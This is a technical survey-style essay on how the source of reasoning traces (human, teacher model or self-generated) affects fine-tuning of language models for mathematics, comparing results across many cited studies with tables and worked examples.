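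To test how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and reaches 9.26 lemons instead of the correct 3. The researchers mixed such traces with the teacher's correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

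| Training set for Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 accuracy | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 0.86 |
| Teacher, correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Teacher, wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

Accuracy falls by five points when a quarter of the traces are flawed and by another two to four points with each further quarter, so the model doesn't seem to ignore bad reasoning up to some threshold. Chandra and colleagues describe the results as tolerance to moderate errors because the mixture with 25% flawed traces still did about as well as the human solutions. It did so only because correct machine-written traces had scored six points higher than the human solutions.

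The starting losses are strong evidence against familiarity as a full explanation. All the machine-written sets, from the correct traces to the wholly flawed ones, start at almost the same loss, yet the resulting accuracies range from 23% to 8%. Gemma-2-2B had a much lower starting loss on the wholly flawed traces than on the human solutions (0.59 against 0.86), but training on the flawed traces gave an accuracy nine points lower than training on the human solutions. It was also lower than the 12% the model scored without examples before fine-tuning. The starting loss evidently depends on the teacher's writing style and very little on whether the mathematics makes sense.

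### Changing the wording

If machine-written text has an advantage that doesn't depend on its reasoning, human solutions should become better training data when a model rewords them. Chandra and colleagues found this in every case they report. The paraphrased solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 by three points for Gemma-2-2B and by seven points for Gemma-2-9B, which did better with them than with the teacher's own correct traces. Llama also did better with human solutions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had paraphrased.

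The MBPP result may be the clearest, because those solutions are bare programs with no explanations to expand. The paraphrasing prompt required the same logic, behaviour and function signature, which leaves little to change except variable names, layout and equivalent ways of writing the same operation. Even so, Qwen scored 46% after training on the paraphrases, compared with 28% after training on the human solutions. The paraphrases may have damaged Qwen's existing ability less rather than taught it more. Qwen may have written better programs before training on the human solutions than after, but the paper doesn't list an MBPP score for the untrained model.

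Perplexity doesn't explain these gains well. Paraphrasing the MATH solutions lowered it only from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a drop in loss of 0.03 per token, about a tenth of the 0.29 gap between the human solutions and the teacher's correct traces at the start of training. Yet the paraphrases recovered three of the six points of accuracy that separated the two for Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is rough, because a perplexity of 3.996 corresponds to a loss of 1.39, not the 0.86 measured for the human solutions at the start of training, so the two measurements must have been made differently. Still, it's hard to see how such a small change in perplexity could have such a large effect.

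The change may have been concentrated in a few important tokens, which would have little effect on an average. The paraphrases may also have changed something other than familiarity. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with the "Final Answer" line that the prompt requests, and the human solution doesn't, so part of the gain may come from learning to state the answer in the expected form. Part of the gain could also be chance, since the repeated runs with five seeds didn't include the paraphrases. Ren and colleagues also compared paraphrases with roughly the same content and found that the wording with lower perplexity did better, but the difference in perplexity was far larger in their pairs.

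In all these experiments, a stronger model wrote the new wording. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the target model do the rewriting. Llama-2-7B-chat received each GSM8K question with its human solution and wrote its own response. If its final answer differed from the human one, they kept the human solution. The method therefore covers every question, unlike filtering for correct answers.

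The rewriting could be very light. In one problem, Lisa earns half of $60, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the question is how much more Lisa earns than Tommy. The human solution gives three calculations on separate lines. Llama's version gives only the same three calculations, written as two sentences after the words "Here is the response".

Llama solved 29.4% of the GSM8K test questions before training, 31.9% after training on the human solutions and 34.4% after training on its own rewritings. These runs used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. When Yang and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the human solutions gave 34.9% and the rewritings 35.0%. With LoRA on the 13-billion-parameter version, training on the rewritings gave a score 1.5 points higher than training on the human solutions. The rewritings' advantage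 on the task itself is small with LoRA and almost disappears when all the parameters are trained.

The effect on other abilities was much larger. Before training, Llama's answers to general instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. This win rate fell to 23% after LoRA training on the human GSM8K solutions but was 67% after training on the rewritings. The model resisted 89% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers before training, compared with 55% after training on the human solutions and 66% after training on the rewritings. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in the training set and found that the model forgot less as that share rose.

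This is good evidence that wording alone can cause forgetting, since the rewritten solutions contain much the same mathematics as the originals. It is much weaker evidence that a model learns more mathematics from solutions in its own wording.

### Changing the order of the steps

A paraphrase normally keeps the steps in place, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the steps or their order and kept much of the style. They used long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it, gives it up and tries another. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and were used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so they are again teacher-generated. Each training set had about 4,600 traces. The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on four mathematics benchmarks. The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the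 model before fine-tuning, but that model's four scores average 54.2.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
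| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

When 70% of the digits were random, the traces were full of false statements like "1 + 1 = 3", but the model still gained more than half as much as it did from the correct traces. Shuffling the steps kept every calculation intact but removed most of the gain. Models trained on shuffled traces copied the wording of reasoning without its function. Over 92% of their responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Responses from models trained on steps from other problems might include a "Case 2" with no Case 1.

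Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. This is too strong, because in their own table replacing every digit did more harm than any change to the structure. Structure and content also can't always be separated. A derivation with its steps in the wrong order is no longer correct, and a step taken from another problem changes the content as well as the structure. Two of the four benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer, so differences of a few points mean little.

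The target model matters too. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 85% of MATH-500 before this training, so it didn't need the traces to learn arithmetic. It could learn from them to check its work and try again, and traces can still teach that habit when their digits are random, but not when their steps are shuffled. Gemma-2-2B could solve only 12% of MATH-500 without examples, so it had more mathematics to learn, and invented formulas in the traces clearly hurt its performance.

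Li and colleagues also compared the long traces with short solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. Training on the short solutions lowered the average from 54.2% to 43.8%. The trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 515 tokens, down from 684, whereas those of the model trained on long traces averaged 3,972. Concise solutions can therefore make a capable model worse by teaching it to write less. This may partly explain why some strong models did worse after training on GSM8K's short human solutions.

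However, structure can't be the whole explanation. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases that followed the human solutions step by step made better training data than the originals, even though their structure was nearly the same.

### Changing only the correctness

A model may also write differently when it makes a mistake, so the wrong traces it produces naturally never isolate correctness completely. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, avoided this problem by generating traces from a template. In one of their datasets, CoTemp QA, each question comes with a list of dated facts about a person. One question is where Morus Hasratyan also worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. The correct trace contains the relation between the two periods ("during") and the relevant fact from the list, that he worked at the History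 Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has the same form but contains the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact. Unlike the wrong traces of Chandra and colleagues, it is always followed by the correct answer.

Correct traces gave better results in four of seven pairings of model and dataset, and incorrect traces did in the other three. With Qwen3-1.7B on CoTemp QA, incorrect traces gave 63.9% and correct ones 52.9%. On MARCO, a set of real search queries, correct traces gave 26.3% and incorrect ones 20.3%.

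Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the form of the traces and ignore their meaning, and the models' outputs fit this. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B responded to the question about Hasratyan by naming the wrong relation, quoting a fact about the Royal Air Force College, and then answering with the History Museum of Armenia. But the task may not need a trace, since training on answers alone gave higher accuracy than training with correct traces in five of the seven pairings. A model that can find the answer directly loses little by writing nonsense first, while a model doing competition mathematics usually has to calculate its answer from the earlier steps. The wholly flawed MATH traces also led to wrong answers, so they gave the model nothing correct to learn. These results therefore don't conflict with the steady decline that Chandra and colleagues found.

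### Readable traces

People usually write solutions for other people, and the qualities that help a reader may not help a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA: long DeepSeek-R1 traces that had reached the right answer, summaries of these written by GPT-4o-mini, explanations GPT-4o-mini based on them, and correct template traces. The DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four target models, all except Qwen3-8B. The template traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

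One hundred people then rated the traces from 1 to 5, each seeing five examples of a single kind. Their ratings put the traces in almost the reverse order. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, they gave the DeepSeek-R1 traces 3.31, the explanations 4.29, the summaries 4.53 and the template traces 4.86. They also found the DeepSeek-R1 traces far more demanding to read, rating the mental effort at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the template traces.

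The four kinds of trace differ greatly in length as well as readability. A template trace is two short statements, and the summaries were limited to 100 words, so the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the target model far more text to learn from and let it write more before answering. The ranking might reflect length alone. Also, none of the traces came from people, and the most readable ones came from a program. Still, the results show that readers' ratings are a poor guide to a trace's value as training data. A summary can help a reader by leaving out failed attempts and checks, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on traces without them lost the whole benefit.

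## Capability: steps the model can follow and steps people leave out

A correct solution in familiar wording may still teach a model little. It may take steps that the target model can't reproduce with its size and knowledge, or it may leave out the search, checks and dead ends that led to the answer. Papers often merge these explanations, but they lead to different predictions. A gap in capability can arise with any author who is better at the task than the target model, whereas leaving out the search is a habit of people who write solutions for other people.

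Suppose a problem asks for the factors of x⁴ + 4 and the solution gives (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) in one line. Someone who knows the identity, or sees that adding and subtracting 4x² gives a difference of two squares, can write that line unaided. A model that can do neither can only memorise the line. This is a problem of capability, and the writer may have thought of the factors at once and left out no steps.

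Suppose the problem is to factor 6x² + 7x − 20. The writer notes that 15 and −8 multiply to −120 and add to 7, splits the middle term accordingly, and gets (3x − 4)(2x + 5). Even a weak model can check each step. But the solution doesn't show how the writer found 15 and −8, perhaps after trying 10 and −12, which add to −2, and 20 and −6, which add to 14. A model trained on many such solutions practises naming a pair without trying others first. On a new problem, it may name the wrong pair and continue with it.

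If the traces contain steps that a small model can't follow, they should hurt that model but help a larger one, or one of the same size with more mathematical training. If the problem is that writers leave out their search for a solution, adding it should help even a model that can already verify every line. The two explanations overlap when a writer skips a routine line, because the omission leaves a larger step for the model to follow.

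### Small models and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-trained models of different sizes on solutions to the MATH training problems. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. In another, a 72-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model each wrote ordinary solutions. Each comparison used only problems that both teacher models had solved. The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on five mathematics benchmarks.

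| Target model | Long traces (QwQ-32B) | Short traces (Qwen2.5-32B) | Large teacher (Qwen2.5-72B) | Small teacher (Qwen2.5-3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
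| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The size of the teacher had a less consistent effect. Only the three smallest models learned more from the small teacher, and several differences are under one point. For comparison, one more correct answer on the 2024 AIME raises the five-test average by 0.7 points.

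A separate teacher model generated nearly all of these traces, but in two cells of the table the target model generated its own. Qwen2.5-3B scored about the same after training on its own solutions (39.4%) as after training on those of the 72-billion-parameter model (39.7%). Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.3% with its own short solutions and 73.0% with QwQ's long ones. For a large enough model, another model's traces can therefore be much better training data than its own.

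Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow strong teachers. They compared two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, one general and one specialised in mathematics. Training on long traces hurt the specialised model much less, and it gained more from the large teacher's traces. Because the models differ in knowledge but not in size, this result supports the capability explanation.

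Other results in the paper suggest a different cause. After training on long traces, Qwen2.5-3B wrote answers averaging 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 after training on short ones, and in one example it repeated itself without ever stopping. It may have copied the length of the traces without learning when to finish, even if it could follow each step. Training on a mixture of one long trace to four short ones gave a score of 45.9%, slightly better than short traces alone, with answers of about 1,250 tokens. If the long traces had been too hard for the model to follow, adding some of them should not have helped. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were markers of style, such as "wait" and "But". The effect of model size is well supported, but there is less support for the claim that small models can't follow the reasoning.

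### Hint Tuning

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to make reasoning models write less, but they also compared a model's own traces with those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The target model first writes traces for 1,000 hard problems. A companion model that doesn't reason at length then attempts each problem, with more and more of the trace in its prompt as a hint. The training example keeps only as much of the trace as the companion needed, or all of it if the companion never succeeds. The hints are used to measure difficulty, and the target model doesn't see them.

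The table gives accuracy (in per cent) on two competitions from 2025, AIME and HMMT, from the paper's comparison of training sets.

| Training traces | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| The model's own | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| The model's own, correct answers only (421) | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| The model's own, with random words as section tags | 56.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 43.3 | 26.7 |
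| External traces, ordinary fine-tuning | 46.6 | 50.0 |

The model scored 7 points higher on AIME and 27 points higher on HMMT after training on its own traces than after training on DeepSeek-R1's. Fan and colleagues conclude that how close the traces are to the target model's own matters more than the teacher's ability. They argue that a stronger model's traces differ from the target's in abstraction, notation and level of detail, so the target has to adopt a new style and learn new reasoning at the same time. This explanation involves both capability and familiarity, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

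Each test has 30 problems, so the leads amount to two problems on AIME and eight on HMMT. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning on external traces is one problem on each test. Replacing the tags that divide the traces with random words, which should hardly matter, changed the scores by two and three problems. On AIME, fine-tuning the model on its own traces made it much worse than before, partly because it learned to use about a third as many tokens.

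The paper's main results average 16 attempts per problem and are more reliable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with nearly the same starting scores reached only 32.7% on HMMT after Hint Tuning, compared with 30.8% after training on 1,000 curated external traces. Across five mathematics tests, it scored 56.4% with its own traces and 51.4% with the external ones, both below its 59.3% before training. The three larger models scored higher with the external traces, by 2.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 3.8 at 14 billion and 6.3 at 32 billion. The evidence that self-generated traces beat a strong teacher's therefore comes from the smallest model. Size may not be the only cause, because the larger models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and Hint Tuning trades some accuracy for brevity.

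### Lines too obvious to write down

Human experts often skip steps they expect readers to fill in. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) calls such solutions "didactic" and cites a geometry solution that relies on an angle being acute without proving it. The paper suggests that such omissions help explain why a model that already reasons in its own way gets much worse when trained directly on expert solutions.

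*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests the effect of missing steps in training solutions. Deleting steps from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems, lowered the accuracy of models trained on them by up to 27.83%. The researchers also removed one to three steps from complete solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find and fill the gaps. They then used this model to repair the NuminaMath solutions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.7% on six benchmarks after training on the repaired set, compared with 43.9% after training on the original. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 56.3% with the repaired set and 52.9% with the original.

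The repairs also add machine-written text, which might help for reasons other than filling gaps. To test this, the researchers inserted new steps at random positions. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when the steps filled real gaps, so placement mattered. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because random insertions raised its score on one set of competition problems by 13.8 points, nearly as much as the 15.6 points from well-placed ones.

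These experiments restore routine lines, such as where a number in a calculation comes from, but they don't restore the attempts a writer abandoned. In the factoring example, a repaired solution would show how to split the middle term using 15 and −8, but not how to find those numbers.

### An attempt to write the search down

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* reports the most direct attempt to have people supply the missing search. The researchers first showed how few traces from a reasoning model are needed. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 20 long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and tested it on 256 problems from recent competitions. It solved 17.1% on single attempts, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that doesn't use long reasoning. With 50 traces, it solved 19.3%. So few examples can't have taught the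 model much mathematics, and they probably changed how it used what it already knew. The same traces didn't produce this change in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which again suggests that a model needs a minimum capability to benefit.

For the human data, the researchers recruited volunteers who had all been competitive problem solvers and were now students, professors and engineers. They solved the same 50 problems and documented their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate reasoning models. The project then revised the solutions three times:

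- The second version divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "But wait..." to mark a mistake or an obstacle.
- The third added a section near the beginning that tries special cases or a much simpler problem, as a teacher might do with a student.
- The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

None of the versions worked. On single attempts, the resulting models solved 5.5%, 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5% of the problems, in that order. The base model solved 5.4% with 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edited the fourth version to add more reflection, accuracy rose to 7.8% with one prompt and 10.0% with another, still about half the accuracy that QwQ's 50 traces gave.

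Length doesn't explain the failure. The human solutions averaged between 2,700 and 3,200 tokens, close to QwQ's 3,400, and a set of QwQ traces averaging only 2,400 tokens still gave 19.7% accuracy. Correctness and reflective phrases don't explain it either. QwQ traces with wrong answers gave 21.2%, and removing the ten most common reflective phrases, such as "but wait," left accuracy at 18.7%.

The researchers offer two reasons. The first is that several people wrote the human solutions, so the style varied, though nobody tested this, for example by having one person write all 50. The second is that people write up a solution after they have solved the problem. They tend to state the conclusion first and then support it, which hides how they found it. A model might instead find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

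The fourth version was meant to correct this, but it did no better than the first. Missing search may not be the cause. Alternatively, the revision may have failed to restore the search, because its writers already knew the answers and could only arrange the steps in a plausible order. A false start that someone adds later under a suitable heading may have little in common with a real one. Recording people while they solve problems for the first time would be a better test. Familiarity also remains a possible explanation, since QwQ and the target model both belong to the Qwen family.

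### How much of the search does a model need?

Li, Cao and colleagues provide better evidence that search matters. They found that training on QwQ's final write-ups alone was harmful. The write-ups came from the same model as the full traces and, like a human solution, gave a clean account of a finished result, though they were also far shorter than the traces.

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, show that a model doesn't need to train on the whole search. They found that detours and repeated checks tend to collect in the middle of a reasoning model's trace, so they cut the middle out. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks after training on the shortened traces and 73.5% with the complete ones. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the corresponding averages were 64.5% and 63.9%. These gains are too small to show that cutting helps,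 but they make it unlikely that every dead end is valuable.

However, the standard method removes only about 20% of the tokens, so much of the exploration remains. Keeping only the end of each trace lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 57.0%. When Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compress the traces while preserving the essential reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 73.5% to 60.1%. This compression is similar to what a person does when writing up a solution, although Claude also changed the wording. It seems that a trace can lose a good part of its search and still be effective training data, but not if it is reduced to a summary.

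### The imitation gap

Researchers in robotics and control call a similar problem the *imitation gap*, which arises when a learner copies an expert who has information the learner lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate it with a row of doors. With four doors, the first gives 1 point but needs a code, which the learner can discover by trial and error. One of the other three doors gives 2 points and the other two each take away 2, and the good door changes at random each round.

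The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. The learner can't see the reason for the expert's choice, only that the expert opens each of the three doors equally often. If it imitates the expert as well as it can, it will pick a door at random and lose two thirds of a point on average. The expert earns 2 points, and a learner that ignored the expert and worked out the code would earn 1.

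In general, let s be the full situation, o the part of it that the learner observes, and π_E(s) the probabilities with which the expert takes each action. Weihs and colleagues prove that a learner flexible enough to follow any policy based on o will end up with

π(o) = E[ π_E(s) | o ]

This is the average of the expert's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the learner. More demonstrations only make the average more exact.

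The missing behaviour is often exploration. In another of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the expert walks straight to it. A learner that can't see that far should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert never turns back, so the learner only learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point more generally, that an expert who sees everything never demonstrates the exploration the learner needs.

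The factoring example is similar. The writer found 15 and −8 on scratch paper, but the target model sees only the polynomial. If it can't compute the pair in one step, it can at best spread its probability over plausible-looking pairs. Trying pairs and checking their sums would be slower but reliable, like working out the code, and the solution never demonstrates it. The analogy isn't exact, because the polynomial determines the pair. The model has the information it needs but can't do the computation in one step, so a more capable model could find the pair without having seen the search. This is one reason capability and omission are hard to separate in practice.

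Work on control also suggests why familiar wording may not be enough. When a learner strays from the expert's path, a common remedy is to let it act and have the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches. *RAIL* (2026) points out that this corrects the straying but doesn't give the learner the information that only the expert has, so the expert's advice still differs between situations that the learner can't tell apart. Similarly, a human solution that a model has put into its own words may be easier to learn from, but it still gives the pair 15 and −8 without showing how to find it.

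*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies the idea to language-model agents. An expert with more private information acts better but is harder for the learner to imitate. The paper therefore analyses a constrained expert, which uses its private information but stays within a fixed distance of what an expert without it would do. For reasoning traces, the equivalent would be a solution that is better than the target model's own but contains only steps the model could plausibly have taken.

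### Strong teachers with unfamiliar traces

Traces unlike what the target model would write don't always harm it. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on traces by DeepSeek-R1 or by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Both training sets covered the same 242,000 mathematics problems, which both teachers had solved. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500.

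One of the target models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2-Base, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces at an earlier stage. Its loss on new DeepSeek-R1 traces started very low and barely changed, while its loss on the gpt-oss traces started much higher and fell gradually. If familiarity determined how much a model learns, training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces should have produced clearly better results. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

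| Target model | Teacher | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | gpt-oss | 83.3 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | gpt-oss | 30.0 | 88.8 | 96.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 88.0 | 97.2 |

The largest difference is two problems out of 30, on AIME for Mistral. Nemotron learned about as much from the unfamiliar traces as from the familiar ones, and the unfamiliar traces also trained it to answer with far fewer tokens. Mistral predates reasoning models, so both kinds of trace were new to it.

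Counting a problem as solved after one success in eight attempts brings most scores close to 100% and could hide a difference in reliability. The comparison also lacks scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it shows that the two teachers were about equally good but can't show how much the models improved with either one. The 14-point lead of QwQ's long traces over Qwen2.5-32B's own short ones is better evidence that a capable model can gain a lot from another model's reasoning.

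The amount of training may explain why unfamiliar traces did so well here, when a smaller gpt-oss model's traces had done poorly in Yang, Lai and colleagues' experiments. Shmidman and colleagues trained on about 11.5 billion tokens, which gave the model ample data to adapt to a new style. Dang and colleagues also found that the advantage of familiar text for their 8-billion-parameter model faded with longer training.

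## Limits of self-generated traces, and human solutions used as hints

Self-generated traces give a model nothing to learn from on a problem it never solves, even if a person has written a good solution. The traces that pass the filter can also contain bad reasoning, and repeated training on them can leave the model with fewer ways to solve problems. Several recent methods therefore show the model part of a human or teacher solution while it writes its own trace.

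### Problems the model rarely solves

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of producing at least one correct trace in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one correct trace is about 28% for p = 0.01 and 3% for p = 0.001. If a set has 300 problems, 100 each with p = 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001, then 32 attempts at each problem yield on average 1,600, 32 and 3 correct traces for the three groups. Keeping one correct trace per problem reduces the imbalance to about 100, 28 and 3, but the easy problems still supply three quarters of the training set. The other 169 or so problems have no correct trace, so they are left out however the traces are chosen.

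Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group's average and GRPO leaves the model unchanged. Such failures are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given 32 attempts at each problem, solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a training set for reinforcement learning.

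Easy problems can also hold back learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that the same model had failed 128 times in a row. After reinforcement learning on these alone, the model solved 13.6% of them on single attempts. This fell to 8.2% when they added 256 easier problems, and to 2.2% when they added 1,000. Part of the drop may be because the hard problems made up a smaller share of the training. But in an experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one, while an equally easy but related one slightly sped it up.

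A model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed 128 times. In new attempts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved these 256 problems 0.57% of the time on average, and a problem with exactly that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

### New solutions, or the same ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own correct samples lets it solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' *pass@k* before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

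The trained models did better on single attempts, but the untrained models overtook them on all the benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

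If training makes a model better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, its average accuracy can rise while its pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, falls. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Its average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 47.6%. But its pass@256 on B falls from 92% to 23%, which lowers its average pass@256 on the two problems from 96% to 61%.

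Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. In these experiments, training on a teacher's traces, unlike training on the model's own samples, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

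Later results show that this narrowing isn't inevitable. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 samples per problem from a more recent 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k over a wide range of k. They attribute the difference to the base model and to using more samples per problem during training (64). Yue and colleagues had mostly used 8, and when they used 32, pass@k improved slightly but the untrained model still scored higher at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. For fine-tuning on self-generated traces specifically, PaLM 2-L trained with ReST-EM had outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested.

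### Right answers from wrong reasoning

False positives are a bigger problem on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning with probability s and by faulty reasoning with probability w. The share of false positives among the traces that pass the filter is w/(s + w). If w is 1%, this share is 2% for a question with s = 50%, but 50% for one with s = 1% and 91% for one with s = 0.1%. Sampling more traces doesn't lower the share, because both kinds increase in the same proportion.

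In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models step by step. The share of false positives among correct answers rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. It also depended on the kind of model. On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical Qwen model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter general Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. In one false positive, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the correct answer.

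The annotators counted a solution as a false positive if it left out essential steps, even if it contained no false statements. Some human solutions in MATH might also fail a strict version of that standard.

A second model can't yet reliably filter out faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting the false positives that people had identified. They also argue that false positives make self-training less effective, because the model learns answers rather than methods, but they didn't train any models to test this. The best evidence of such harm is indirect: STaR got worse when a higher sampling temperature let in more false positives, and Mistral's poor result with its own ECQA traces may have had the same cause.

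Most hard questions seem to have some sound traces among those that pass. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 GSM8K questions that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. But a method that keeps one passing trace at random can easily pick an unsound one.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) shows that some false positives matter more than others. A model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 has made a harmless error if the question asks for the absolute value of x. A more serious case is what the paper calls a "miracle step", where after some confused work the solution suddenly states that x = 1003, which is correct but doesn't follow from anything before it. One explanation the paper considers is that the model has memorised the answer. If so, the model may have had the answer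 in advance even when it wrote the trace without a hint.

### Training on unfiltered output

A single round of training on unfiltered samples changes a model only at random, but over many rounds the random changes add up. Suppose a model uses a certain method on a question with probability p. It writes n solutions, and a new model learns to use each method exactly as often as it appears in them. The new probability p′ equals p on average, but the variety of methods, measured by p(1 − p), tends to shrink:

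E[ p′(1 − p′) ] = (1 − 1/n) · p(1 − p)

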